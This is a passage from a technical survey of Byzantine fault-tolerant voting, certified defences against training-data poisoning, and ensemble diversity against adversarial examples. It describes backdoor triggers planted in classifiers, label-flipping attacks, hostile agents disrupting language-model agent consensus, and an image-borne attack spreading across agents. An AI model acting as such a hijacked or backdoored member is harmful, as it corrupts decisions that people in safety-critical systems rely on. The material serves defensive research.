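Castro and Liskov's protocol, known as PBFT, keeps several copies of a service, such as a file store, in step with one another. One copy is the *primary*. A client sends it a request, and the copies handle the request in three phases. With f = 1 and four copies, they work as follows:

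1. *Pre-prepare.* The primary gives the request a sequence number and sends that number to the other three copies.
2. *Prepare.* Each copy that accepts the number tells all the others. A copy is "prepared" once it has the request, the primary's message and matching messages from 2f = 2 copies other than the primary, which may include itself.
3. *Commit.* Each prepared copy announces that it is prepared. When a copy has 2f + 1 = 3 matching announcements, including its own, it carries out the request.

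Every copy then replies to the client, which accepts a result once f + 1 = 2 copies have sent it. The first two phases prevent a dishonest primary from giving two requests the same number, because any two quorums share a healthy copy. The commit phase preserves the order when the primary appears to have failed and another copy takes over. The protocol is safe regardless of timing, but the copies finish a request only if message delays don't keep growing. In a test, a file system using the protocol was only 3 percent slower than the standard version without copies.

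PBFT makes the copies agree on the order of requests but not on the answers. Castro and Liskov require the copies to be deterministic and to start in the same state, so healthy copies that process the same requests in the same order give identical answers. Two matching replies are then enough to accept an answer, because at least one comes from a healthy copy and is therefore right.

Healthy classifiers sometimes disagree, so two matching replies are weaker evidence than they would be if healthy classifiers always agreed. Suppose that two healthy members answer "stop", a third healthy member answers "speed limit 50", and the hijacked member copies the third. Both labels then have two matching replies, and the client accepts whichever pair arrives first.

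In PBFT, the client also does its own counting. If a single controller operates the brakes and receives every label, it is already a trusted vote counter, and 2f + 1 members and a plain count are enough. An agreement protocol is useful when several components must act on the result without contradicting one another.

### Agreeing on the right label

Lamport and colleagues also wanted to stop a few traitors from making the loyal generals adopt a bad plan, but they did not try to define a bad plan. They argue that a few traitors can change a majority vote only when the loyal generals are almost evenly split, in which case neither decision could be called bad. This may be fair for generals choosing between attack and retreat, but it doesn't hold for classifiers labelling a traffic sign, because one of the two labels can be plainly wrong even when the classifiers are evenly split.

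Protocols usually guarantee *validity*, which most commonly means that if all healthy members start with the same value, the protocol outputs that value. The guarantee no longer applies if one healthy member starts with a different value. With more than two labels, the output can then be one that only a compromised member proposed.

*Strong validity* rules this out by requiring the output to be some healthy member's label. Xu and colleagues cite an earlier result that no protocol can guarantee it unless n is greater than f times the number of possible labels. With 40 traffic signs and one attacker, that means at least 41 members. The group must be this large because healthy votes might scatter over all the labels. If more than f healthy members vote for the same label, a smaller group can guarantee strong validity.

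Even strong validity would allow the label of a single mistaken member to win. Xu and colleagues therefore define *voting validity*, which requires the output to be the label with the most votes among the healthy members. Their example has ten members, three of them compromised. The seven healthy members vote 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2 and 3, so the output should be 0. If the attackers all vote for 1, every healthy member counts five votes for 1 and only three for 0.

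No protocol can guarantee voting validity for every possible set of healthy votes, even with a single attacker. It becomes possible when the leading label is more than f votes ahead among the healthy members. Let B be the number of healthy votes for the runner-up and C the number for all other losing labels. Xu and colleagues give a protocol that works, with a time limit on messages, if

n > max(3f, 2f + 2B + C).

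When the leading label is correct, the second term gives the earlier condition for votes with a trusted voter, n > 2f + w + w₁. The B + C votes for other labels are then the healthy members' mistakes, with B of them on the most common wrong label. Removing the trusted voter therefore adds only the requirement n > 3f. The second term is the larger one when mistakes by healthy members are common.

In a group of four with one attacker, the condition requires all three healthy members to agree. If each is right 90 percent of the time, independently and with two labels, all three are right on 72.9 percent of pictures. A group of three with one attacker and a trusted voter gets 81.0 percent, because a group of four can tie at two votes each. Adding a fifth, healthy member to the group of four raises its figure to 94.8 percent, so 3f + 1, like 2f + 1, is a poor choice of group size.

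The protocol begins when one member announces the question in a way that guarantees all healthy members receive the same one. The members then send each other their votes, and each proposes the label that leads its own count. A member can propose a label before all the votes arrive, as long as the label would stay ahead even if every missing vote went to the runner-up. A member outputs a label when n − f members have proposed it.

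Xu and colleagues also offer a version for safety-critical systems, in which a member proposes a label only if it leads by more than f votes in the member's own count. Attackers can add at most f votes to this lead, so the label must also lead among the healthy members. A member then needs only f + 1 matching proposals to output the label. All healthy members are certain to produce an output if the label's lead among them exceeds 2f. Otherwise, they may never produce one, but any output they do produce is the healthy members' choice.

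The safer version can also leave one healthy member acting on a label while the others wait. Suppose that f = 1 and that the leading label is ahead by one vote among the healthy members. The attacker sends one member a vote for the leading label and sends the rest a vote for the runner-up. The first member sees a lead of two and proposes the leading label. The attacker then sends its own proposal to just one healthy member, which now has two proposals and acts, while the others keep waiting. A car would need a further rule to prevent this split among its computers.

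When a vote fails to finish, Xu and colleagues suggest that members reconsider their preferences and vote again. They also suggest that a member undecided between two options vote for a third, because a vote for the runner-up would reduce the leader's margin more. That may suit people or robots choosing a plan, but a classifier's label is evidence about the picture and loses its value if the classifier changes it to help the group agree. A car's classifiers could more sensibly vote again on the next camera image.

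### A proposal to run AI models this way

In *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, John deVadoss and Matthias Artzt propose running several AI models as peers under such a protocol. To tolerate one compromised model, a designer would run four, ideally from different suppliers and on different hardware. One model, the leader, proposes an output, and the others decide whether to approve it in the three phases of PBFT. If they do not approve it, another model becomes the leader. The system can restart or replace a model that the others repeatedly outvote.

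The proposal describes an architecture but reports no experiments. Its main difficulty is deciding when a model should approve an output. In PBFT, the other copies check a request's signature and number but don't judge an answer. If the models likewise approve any properly formed proposal, a hijacked leader can propose "speed limit 50" and three healthy models will confirm it.

Alternatively, each model can approve only the label it would have chosen itself, so three of the four must match. With one hijacked model and the same assumptions as before, the three healthy models are all right on 72.9 percent of pictures, and the system outputs the right label once a healthy model leads. On another 24.3 percent, one healthy model is wrong, and the hijacked one can block any output by withholding its approval. On the remaining 2.8 percent, at least two healthy models are wrong, and the hijacked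 one can help the wrong label get approved. A trusted voter that required three matching labels would give the same figures, so the protocol removes the need for that voter but doesn't make the output more accurate.

The proposed quorum may also be too small. In an example with five models, of which one may be compromised (f = 1), deVadoss and Artzt would let a robot act after "at least 3 (or 4)" models approve. Two groups of three out of five may share only the compromised model, which could then get two different commands approved by voting for both. Requiring four approvals would prevent this.

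DeVadoss and Artzt give a driving example in which four of five models classify an object as a plastic bag and the fifth classifies it as a person, so the car drives on. They present this as a success because they assume the fifth model is wrong. If it were right, the votes would be the same and the car would still drive on. They acknowledge that requiring more models to agree before raising an alarm leads to more missed hazards. They also concede that models with the same bias could consistently agree on a bad decision, and that the guarantee fails if a single flaw affects more than f models, where f is the number of faulty models the system is designed to tolerate. Tolerating one fault also takes four times the computation.

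One proposal for future work is to weight each vote by the uncertainty that the model reports. This would help if a camera model in fog reported high uncertainty, but a compromised model could exploit the weighting, just as it could exploit an average of scores.

### Language-model agents that try to agree

In the protocols above, ordinary software follows fixed rules. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) instead tests whether language models can reach agreement by talking to one another. Each honest agent starts with a random number from 0 to 50. In every round, the agents send each other a number and a reason for it, then vote on whether to stop. The game ends when two thirds of all agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. It counts as a success only if all the honest agents hold the same number and one of them started with it.

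The agents often failed to reach agreement even when none of them was hostile. Across 600 runs with groups of four, eight and sixteen, 41.6 percent succeeded. The larger model, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67.4 percent of its runs, and the smaller, Qwen3-8B, in 15.8 percent. Mentioning in the instructions that hostile agents might be present lowered Qwen3-14B's success rate from 75.4 to 59.1 percent. With no hostile agents and reliable messages, a program that always adopts the lowest number from the first round would succeed every time. The test therefore shows how well these models improvise an agreement, and has little bearing on protocols that software could run for them.

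Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four hostile agents to eight honest Qwen3-14B agents, running each setup 25 times. Success became even rarer, and just one hostile agent did serious harm. Most failures happened because the group ran out of rounds before agreeing. The honest agents rarely settled on a bad number.

The stopping rule probably contributed to this. With three or four hostile agents, the group has 11 or 12 members and needs eight votes to stop. The hostile agents are instructed that voting to continue is usually best, so stopping usually requires the votes of all eight honest agents. On the other hand, stronger attackers might have done more damage. Each attacker here had to send the same message to everyone, and all of them followed a single strategy.

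In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) object that an earlier scheme, CP-WBFT, favours answers with high self-reported confidence and so relies on hostile agents to report their confidence honestly. In their alternative, each agent scores the answers it receives, discards up to a set number of those that score below its own, and revises its answer using the rest. The agents repeat this for six rounds.

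One test used 100 mathematics problems and seven agents: four running GPT-4o mini, two running the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, and one hostile. The hostile agent sent a weak model's answer and claimed a confidence of 1.0. Under CP-WBFT, the stronger agents' accuracy fell from about 80 percent to between 41 and 50 percent, depending on which agents could communicate. With the new method, it stayed between 77 and 80 percent. The objection to self-reported confidence therefore looks sound, at least for this attack, the only one tested.

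The evidence that the agents benefit from consulting each other is weaker. In another test, four agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol faced three hostile ones on problems from a mathematics tournament. Each of the four solved every problem alone, so a plain majority vote among the seven would always have been right. After six rounds of discussion, the four agents' accuracy was 93 percent with the new method and 10 percent with CP-WBFT. The new method also needs 91 model calls per problem, compared with seven for a plain vote. Smaller models did improve with the new method. On 500 mathematics problems, the stronger agents' accuracy rose from about 68 percent to 71–72 percent, and the weaker agents' accuracy rose from 42–44 percent to 55–60 percent.

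The method also doesn't guarantee agreement. Each agent finishes with its own answer, and someone still has to count them. Lee and colleagues prove that any answer an agent keeps scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent, but a high-scoring answer can still be wrong. They warn that an overconfident agent may reject correct answers from its neighbours. If the agents share a misconception, as language models often do, they may all give the same wrong answer a high score.

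### Whether the classical guarantees apply

Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, argues that classical guarantees are "inapplicable" to networks of LLM-based agents because classical protocols assume deterministic, verifiable behaviour and a fixed, known number of compromised members. Language models give varying outputs for reasons that are hard to inspect, and the number of compromised agents can grow while the system runs.

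The theory of Byzantine fault tolerance places no limit on how a compromised member behaves, so it already covers random or opaque misbehaviour. PBFT requires its healthy copies to be deterministic, but the generals in the 1982 problem may hold different opinions. Software can sign whatever label a model produces and pass it on, and the healthy members will then agree on the list of votes however random each label was. With classifiers, though, this agreement no longer guarantees a correct answer, which depends on the members' error rates.

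Chu also credits Yongrae Jo and Chanik Park with a proof that language-model agents need new ways of verifying behaviour, which no classical protocol provides. But Lee and colleagues describe a 2025 system by the same two researchers as a leaderless method that filters answers by evaluators' scores. Chu's summary alone is therefore weak evidence for an impossibility result.

Growth in the number of compromised members is a more serious problem. PBFT works without information on how many copies are compromised or which ones, but no more than f may be compromised at the same time. Chu describes an experiment in which one altered image, passed from agent to agent, took over more than a million agents. No value of f covers an attack that spreads like this. The agents in both sets of tests read free text from one another, so such an attack could spread during the vote itself. If the members exchange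 only labels from a fixed list, and ordinary software counts the votes, a hijacked member can still report a false vote but has no text in which to send instructions to the others.

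## Poisoned training data and votes with bounded influence

If each training example goes to only one member, ten poisoned examples can compromise at most ten members. When the winning output leads by enough votes, the poisoned examples cannot have decided it.

### Deep Partition Aggregation

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, build such a vote in three steps:

1. *Divide the data.* A hash function, which is a fixed formula that turns any example into a number, assigns each example to one of k parts. For pictures, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values, divide by k and use the remainder.
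2. *Train the members.* Each part trains one member, so n = k.
3. *Vote.* Every member labels the new picture, and the label with the most votes wins. A tie goes to the label that comes first in a fixed list.

The hash must depend only on the example itself. If the system assigned examples to parts in turn, an attacker could insert one example at the start, shift every later example into a different part and change all k members. Training must also be repeatable, so that the same part always produces the same member. Levine and Feizi therefore sort the examples in each part and fix the random seed.

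Even when each member trains on a separate part of the data, one example can affect every member through a shared calculation. Levine and Feizi borrowed a network design that adjusted its input pictures using statistics from the whole training set, so they replaced these with separate statistics for each part.

### A certificate for fifty members

A *certificate* is a proof, for one input, that the output cannot change under a stated amount of tampering. Levine and Feizi measure tampering by the number of examples that an attacker adds to the training data or removes from it. Each such change affects one part and therefore at most one member. By the vote-gap rule, ρ changes shrink the winner's lead over any rival by at most 2ρ. The winner survives if it is still ahead, or if the two are level and it comes first in the list. The output is therefore safe against

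ρ = (votes for the winner − votes for the rival − t)/2, rounded down,

where t is 1 if the rival comes first in the list and 0 if the winner does. The certificate is the smallest ρ over all rivals.

Suppose 50 members classify a stop sign. Thirty vote "stop", twelve vote "speed limit 50", and the other eight split their votes among several other signs. The gap is 18. If "stop" comes first in the list, the certificate is 9, because nine changed votes produce a 21–21 tie that "stop" wins. If "speed limit 50" comes first, it would win that tie, so the certificate is 8.

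Altering a picture counts as two changes, because the old version leaves one part and the new version may enter another. A certificate of 9 therefore covers nine added pictures but only four altered ones. An attacker may be able to choose which member each picture reaches, because pixel sums are easy to manipulate. The certificate still holds in that case, because it assumes that every change flips a different member's vote.

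Like the vote-gap check, the certificate applies to votes that the attacker may already have tampered with. If the certificate is 9 and the attacker made at most 9 changes, training on the clean data would have given the same output. This guarantee also covers hidden triggers, such as the yellow square that makes a poisoned member misread a stop sign. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) adds the condition that the trigger must not fool members trained on clean data.

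### The price in accuracy

Levine and Feizi tested the method on MNIST handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs. The last column of the table gives the number of changes to the training data that at least half of the test pictures withstand while keeping the right label.

| Data | Parts | Examples per member | Accuracy of one member | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
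| Digits | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Digits | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 784 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 392 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

A vote can be accurate even when its members are weak, if their mistakes are spread across different wrong answers. With 3,000 parts, each member learns from about 20 digits and is wrong slightly more than half of the time, yet the vote is right on 93.4 percent of the test digits. Members trained on traffic signs run short of examples with fewer parts because there are 43 kinds of sign. With 50 parts, a member has on average about 18 pictures of each kind, and with 100 parts only nine. With k parts, a certificate can never exceed k/2, so adding parts raises this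 limit. But it also makes the members less accurate and the vote gaps smaller, and on traffic signs doubling the parts lowered both accuracy and protection.

These figures are pessimistic in one respect, because they are calculated as if the attacker could poison the training data differently for each test image. A real attacker has to choose one set of poisoned examples for all the images.

The loss of accuracy is larger on harder tasks. Wang and Feizi used a reduced-size version of ImageNet, with 1.28 million training pictures in a thousand categories. A single network was right on 52.5 percent of test pictures, a vote among three members on 35.9 percent and a vote among sixteen on 18.3 percent. Three members can withstand at most one added picture, and that protection lowered accuracy by almost 17 points. The members were also narrower networks, to save computation, but halving the width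 of a single network from 128 to 64 lowered accuracy by less than two points, so most of the loss must come from dividing the data. Training all sixteen members took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 for the single network, although the vote was slower to use.

The loss almost disappears if the attacker can change only labels, for example when a car maker takes its own photographs but pays outsiders to label them. Each member can then learn visual features from all the pictures, and only the labels need to be divided among the members. In Levine and Feizi's version of this scheme, 400 members reached 95.8 percent accuracy on traffic signs, and the guarantee held against 176 changed labels for at least half of the test pictures. The guarantee fails if the attacker can also alter pictures, because altered pictures can affect every member through the shared features.

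### Random samples, overlapping parts and a second round

*Bagging* is an older way to build an ensemble, with each member trained on its own random sample of the data. If each member draws 1,000 examples from 50,000, one poisoned example reaches about 2 percent of the members, the same share as with 50 separate parts, but chance determines which ones. Levine and Feizi report that Jia, Cao and Gong derived certificates for bagging at about the same time as their own. The bagging certificates hold only with a certain probability, and their median was smaller than Levine and Feizi's on digits and CIFAR-10.

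*Finite Aggregation*, as described in *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023), keeps the fixed hash but lets the parts overlap. With k = 50 and an overlap of d = 16, the hash sorts the examples into 800 small buckets. Each bucket goes to 16 of 800 members, so one poisoned example again reaches 2 percent of them. But the attacker can no longer aim every poisoned example at a member that votes for the winner, as is possible with separate parts. Each bucket reaches a fixed group of 16, and some of them may already vote for the rival, so poisoning it gains the attacker fewer votes. The certificate counts how many of the most damaging buckets the attacker would need to poison to change the winner.

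The overlap multiplies the training time by d. On CIFAR-10 with k = 250, Finite Aggregation with d = 16 took 47.3 hours, compared with about three hours for separate parts. Finite Aggregation helps most against small attacks and can do worse than separate parts against large ones.

Rezaei and colleagues instead change how the votes are counted. In their run-off election, the two labels with the most votes go to a second round, in which every member votes for whichever of the two it scores higher. Members that first voted for a third label therefore also affect the result. In the stop-sign example, suppose six of the eight scattered members score "stop" above "speed limit 50". The second round then ends 36–14, and the gap of 22 would withstand eleven changes instead of nine.

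A second round also creates new ways to attack. Poison could lift two other labels above "stop" in the first round and eliminate it, or replace "speed limit 50" in the run-off with a third label that is more likely to beat "stop". Rezaei and colleagues calculate how much poison each route needs and base the certificate on the smallest amount. In their tests, the run-off raised the share of pictures with a certified right label by up to 4.7 points on digits and about 3 points on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, compared with plain voting among separate parts. It requires no extra training, but it can slightly lower accuracy when there is little or no poison, because it also counts members that classify the picture poorly.

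They report much larger gains, up to 27 points over Finite Aggregation, when each member is itself an average of several networks trained on the same part. Most of this gain comes from the averaging, since the run-off adds at most 3.7 points. The largest figure looks doubtful. On CIFAR-10 with 50 parts and 20 changes, averaging 32 networks instead of 16 raised the certified share from 27.5 to 47.6 percent, but the same step added less than half a point in the corresponding test on traffic signs.

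### Certificates that look inside the members

All these certificates assume that a single poisoned example can change the vote of any member trained on it, which is often far too pessimistic. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) calculate how many training labels an attacker would have to change to switch each member's vote to each other class. They then find the fewest label changes that would change the winning class.

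Suppose that ten members split 8–2 and that the winner also wins ties. The attacker has to turn four votes to change the result. If changing one label is enough to turn a member, the vote withstands three changed labels. If turning each member takes 40 changed labels, the attacker needs 160, so the vote withstands 159.

The number for each member is hard to find. Mohgaonkar and colleagues use a mathematical equivalence between infinitely wide neural networks and *kernel methods*, which compare a new picture with every training picture. Under their training settings, the output is a weighted sum of the training labels. With two labels, the attacker does best by changing the most influential label, then the next most influential, until the output changes. With more labels, the number needed to turn a member to a particular label is harder to calculate exactly, so they compute close upper and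 lower bounds.

On CIFAR-10, the median correctly classified picture withstood 219 changed labels with ten members but 173 with 1,000. On digits, it withstood 356 with 12 members and 82 with 1,200. Dividing the data among many members therefore made these members less robust. An older certificate could not have shown this, because it would have certified ten members against at most five changes. In several tests, a single model trained on all the data had higher certified accuracy than a vote among models of the same kind.

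These comparisons keep the type of member the same, and their results are not the best reported. Levine and Feizi had reported 392 changed labels for CIFAR-10 with 1,000 parts, using a stricter measure that includes wrongly classified pictures. The new certificates cover only changed labels, and those for the kernel methods are exact for neural networks only in the limit of infinite width. A single model gives no protection if someone hijacks it after training, so a system that faces both poisoned data and hijacking still needs several members.

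### How much poison any defence can withstand

Better counting rules may bring only limited improvement. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) proposes a limit on how many poisoned training examples any defence can withstand, whether or not it uses a vote. Suppose the training set has N examples, and the most efficient learning method needs m clean examples to label a given picture reliably. The conjectured limit is then N/m poisoned examples, up to a constant factor that the conjecture does not specify. With N = 50,000 and m = 1,000, the limit would be on the order of 50.

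The reasoning compares two possible worlds in which the picture has different correct labels. Suppose the training data from these worlds differ in only one example per thousand. A learner then needs on the order of a thousand examples before it is likely to see any difference. The same small difference lets an attacker make data from one world look exactly like data from the other by changing one example per thousand, and no learner could then tell which label is correct.

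Wang and colleagues prove the limit for three simplified tasks. In the first, the learner can already separate the categories perfectly and only has to learn their names. In the second, it has to memorise each input separately. In the third, each category forms a round cloud of points with a bell-shaped spread. The limit remains a conjecture for realistic pictures. Because the limit applies to each picture separately, an easily recognised digit should withstand more poisoned data than an ambiguous one.

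If the conjecture is right, Deep Partition Aggregation is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided that its members learn efficiently. A designer can divide N examples into N/m parts, each just large enough to train a useful member. If the right label then leads by a fixed share of the votes, the certificate grows in proportion to N/m, as the limit does. A constant factor of five, however, would matter a great deal to anyone building such a system.

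The conjecture also suggests that designers should look for members that learn from fewer examples. Wang and colleagues trained members on randomly altered copies of their pictures, with smaller batches and many more passes through the data. These members reached the same accuracy with half as much data on CIFAR-10 and between a quarter and a third as much on traffic signs. The designers could then split the data into more parts, and at similar certified accuracy the vote withstood roughly twice as many changes on CIFAR-10 and more than three times as many on traffic signs. Collecting more data of the same kind would also raise N/m, but the tolerable share of poison, about 1/m, would stay the same.

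### Contributors who supply whole members

In *federated learning*, several organisations train a model together while keeping their data private. A hostile organisation can poison all of its own data, so counting poisoned examples is no longer useful. The same certificate works if the designer counts hostile organisations and lets each one influence only one member. Suppose 100 organisations form 20 groups of five, and each group trains one model. If "stop" beats "speed limit 50" by 15 votes to four, with one vote for another sign, the gap of 11 is large enough for "stop" to win despite five hostile organisations, even if each is in a different group.

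Muallem, Kausar and colleagues (2026), in *BRFID*, tested a simpler arrangement for detecting attacks on computer networks. Three organisations each trained 100 decision trees on their own traffic records, and a server combined all 300 in one vote. One organisation was hostile and reversed up to 60 percent of its training labels. The combined vote's accuracy stayed between 99.94 and 99.96 percent because the 200 trees from the other two organisations outvoted the hostile organisation's 100. The accuracy of the hostile organisation's own trees fell from 99.96 to 84.33 percent, so a server with its own test records could have detected them.

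This result comes from one simulation and doesn't show how well the vote would withstand stronger attacks. The poisoning may also have been weaker than described. A forest trained on records with 60 percent of the labels reversed at random should be wrong on most test records, yet this one was right on 84 percent. An attacker could instead submit 100 trees that always vote for the wrong answer, and the right answer would then need 151 votes from the 200 honest trees. If one honest organisation had rarely seen one type of attack and most of its trees missed it, the vote would give the wrong answer. The 300 trees therefore offer little more protection than three members with one hijacked. Hostile trees that miss only one type of attack might also pass the server's accuracy test.

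### Measured attacks and accidental faults

A vote can withstand much more poison than its certificate covers. Wang and Feizi poisoned ImageNet data by adding a one-pixel black dot to 1,281 pictures and labelling them all as one category. The dot then fooled a single network on 67 percent of test pictures, but fooled a vote among sixteen members on only 0.35 percent. The certificate for sixteen members covers at most eight changes. Each member received only about 80 of the poisoned pictures, apparently too few to learn to associate the dot with the category.

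The vote gave much less protection against a more visible trigger. When Wang and Feizi used a black square 16 pixels wide, 128 poisoned pictures were enough to fool the single network 95 percent of the time and the vote 84 percent, although each member of the vote had received only about eight of them. The measured protection therefore depends on how easily a member learns the trigger, and an attacker can choose a trigger that is easy to learn.

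Accidental faults are different again because nobody chose them to do harm. In *Understanding the Resilience of Neural Network Ensembles against Faulty Training Data*, Chan, Narayanan and colleagues mislabelled, repeated or removed training examples at random. They trained seven networks of different designs on the same faulty data, so every fault could reach every member. The table shows the majority vote's accuracy when 30 percent of the examples were affected, with the best single network's in brackets.

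| Fault | Digits | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% (99.0%) | 90.3% (92.8%) | 92.4% (94.7%) |
| Repeated examples | 98.8% (99.0%) | 86.9% (84.6%) | 92.0% (93.2%) |
| Removed examples | 98.7% (97.1%) | 82.0% (79.4%) | 88.3% (86.4%) |
| Wrong labels | 97.6% (95.3%) | 79.9% (72.7%) | 91.6% (89.0%) |

On traffic signs, 30 percent amounts to almost 12,000 wrong labels, which lower the vote's accuracy by less than one point. Levine and Feizi's certificates for the same collection cover about 20 changes on half of the pictures. The gap is large because random mistakes mostly cancel out. With 43 kinds of sign, 70 percent of stop-sign pictures keep the right label, while each wrong label appears on only about 0.7 percent. An attacker would concentrate the wrong labels on one target. Since all seven networks train on the same data, no certificate based on splitting the data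 into separate parts would apply.

With clean data, the best network beat the vote on all three collections, but it lost to the vote whenever examples were missing or mislabelled. The most accurate networks on clean data were not always the most resilient. Chan and colleagues conclude that simple majority voting is enough in most cases and that plurality voting makes little difference. But the choice could matter in one of their own examples, where half of the training labels were wrong. Three networks recognised a 70 km/h sign and the other four gave four different wrong answers, so a majority voter would abstain while a plurality voter would output the right label.

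They also found that going from three networks to five helped more than going from five to seven. They measured this by how much more the votes scattered when the majority was wrong than when it was right, which indicates how well a system could detect its own errors, not how often it is right. They added the most resilient networks first, so the sixth and seventh were weaker than the rest. A designer with seven equally good networks might gain more from the last two.

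## One altered input that fools many members

Splitting the training data keeps a poisoned example away from most members, but every member still classifies the same image. An attacker who alters that image, for example by putting a sticker on a stop sign, can fool many members without compromising any of them. A design that tolerates two hijacked members out of seven therefore doesn't guarantee protection against this attack.

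A designer could count each fooled member as a healthy member that is wrong, and include it in w in the condition n > 2(f + w). The condition is still correct, but nothing keeps w small. Ordinary shared mistakes depend on which pictures happen to be hard, but an attacker searches for an alteration that makes w as large as possible.

### What the attacker has to find

An *adversarial example* is a slightly altered input that a classifier gets wrong although it labelled the original correctly. Most studies scale each pixel's brightness to a range from 0 to 1 and then limit the alteration in one of two ways. A *per-pixel limit* caps the change to each pixel. A limit of 0.03 allows a change of about eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. A *distance limit* caps the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a large change to one pixel leaves less room to change the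 others.

The attacker usually tries to raise a member's *loss*, a number that rises as the member's score for the right label falls. The *gradient* of the loss has one value per pixel and gives the direction in which a small alteration raises the loss fastest. Projected gradient descent, the ten-step attack in the traffic-sign tests, follows this gradient in small steps. In a *white-box* attack, the attacker knows the members' weights and can compute the gradients directly. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker typically trains a substitute model, alters pictures to fool it and relies on transfer.

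*TRS* (2021) defines transfer for one picture and two models. Both models must label the original correctly, and an alteration made to fool one must also make the other err. In a *targeted* attack, both must output the particular wrong label the attacker wants. This matters in a vote because members that make different mistakes may not give any one wrong label enough votes to win. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Neural Network Ensembles against Deception*, note that different models are unlikely to give an altered picture the same wrong label.

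Suppose r of the n members still vote for the right label on the altered picture and v vote for the most popular wrong one. A plurality voter outputs the wrong label if v exceeds r, and a majority voter does so only if v exceeds n/2. With five members, an alteration that leaves one right vote and splits the others 2–1–1 fools a plurality voter but makes a majority voter abstain. If the voter requires unanimity, the attacker has to make all five members choose the same wrong label. Under any of these rules, one alteration has to fool enough members at once, and diversity training is meant to make such alterations rare.

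### How much diversity could gain

A simplified case gives an idea of the possible gain. Suppose that each member's gradient is the same everywhere and that an alteration of length 1 along this gradient is just enough to fool the member. The *cosine similarity* c of two gradients is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. If every pair has similarity c, the shortest alteration that fools m members at once has length

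√(m/(1 + (m − 1)c)).

Fooling two of three members, a majority, takes a change of length 1 if their gradients are identical, 1.41 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are 120 degrees apart. Fooling four of seven members with gradients at right angles also takes a length of 2. The more gradients there are, the less strongly they can all oppose one another. If every pair among five gradients has the same similarity, that similarity can't be below −0.25. Even perfect diversity therefore makes the attacker's task at most a few times harder in groups of this size.

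The calculation applies to a distance limit, but a per-pixel limit can eliminate the gain. Suppose one member uses only the left half of the picture and another uses only the right half. Their gradients are at right angles, but the attacker can alter both halves up to the limit, so fooling both members requires no higher limit than fooling the more robust one. Most of the tests described below use per-pixel limits.

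### Training members to fail differently

*Adaptive Diversity Promoting*, which Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, separates the scores that members give to wrong labels. It trains all members together and minimises

(sum of the members' losses) − α × (entropy of the average scores) − β × log(diversity),

where α and β set the importance of the extra terms. To measure diversity, the method removes the right label's score from each member's score vector, scales the rest to length 1 and takes the squared volume that these vectors span. For two members this is 1 − c², where c is now the similarity of their remaining scores. If both give everything that "stop" leaves over to "speed limit 50", their diversity is 0. If one gives it to "speed limit 50" and the other to "give way", their diversity is 1.

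The entropy term keeps some score on the wrong labels, because entropy is highest when scores are spread evenly over the labels. Pang and colleagues prove that without this term, the diversity term has no effect on the best solution, because training then puts the whole score on the right label and leaves no scores on the wrong labels to separate. The method also needs enough labels, since two labels leave only one wrong answer and ten labels allow at most nine fully diverse members. The method is meant to make an alteration that fools one member less likely to fool the rest, but the training terms do not directly control how members react to an altered picture.

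Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, separate the members' gradients instead. They minimise

(average loss of the members) + λ × log(sum over all pairs of e^c),

where c is the similarity of a pair's gradients and λ sets the weight of the second term. That term is a smooth substitute for the highest similarity among the pairs. If two members' gradients are misaligned, a small change that raises one member's loss should do little to the other's, or even lower it.

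The tests used only black-box attacks, in which the attacker knew the members' architecture and training data and trained a five-member copy. For one network design on CIFAR-10, with each pixel changed by at most 0.03, the worst of five attacks cut accuracy to 8.8 percent for an ordinary ensemble and 35.0 percent for the diverse one. Diversity training lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from 85.1 to 82.4 percent. An existing method that trains members on altered pictures kept 59.9 percent accuracy under the worst attack, and combining the two methods raised this to 66.9 percent.

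### Why the members must also be smooth

*TRS*, short for "Transferability Reduced Smooth", adds an objection to this approach: a gradient describes how a model responds only to very small changes in a picture. Two models' decision boundaries, where their labels change, can zigzag side by side and cross at right angles almost everywhere. The gradients then look unrelated, but an alteration that crosses one boundary soon crosses the other too.

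A model is *β-smooth* if moving the picture by a distance t changes the gradient by at most βt. A low β means that gradients measured at the original picture still describe the model a short distance away. For a targeted attack with distance limit ε, *TRS* proves that the chance of transfer is at most

(sum of the two models' average losses) / (ℓ − εB(1 + √((1 + s)/2)) − βε²),

provided that the denominator is positive. Here ℓ is the lowest loss that either model has for the attacker's label on the original inputs, B is an upper limit on the length of the gradients, and s is the highest similarity between the two models' gradients.

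When one alteration acts on both models at once, the square root is the fraction of its full effect that it can have on each. Changing s from 1 to 0 lowers the bracket only from 2 to 1.71, and a large βε² can cancel that gain. Shortening the gradients and smoothing the models may therefore improve the bound more than setting the gradients at right angles.

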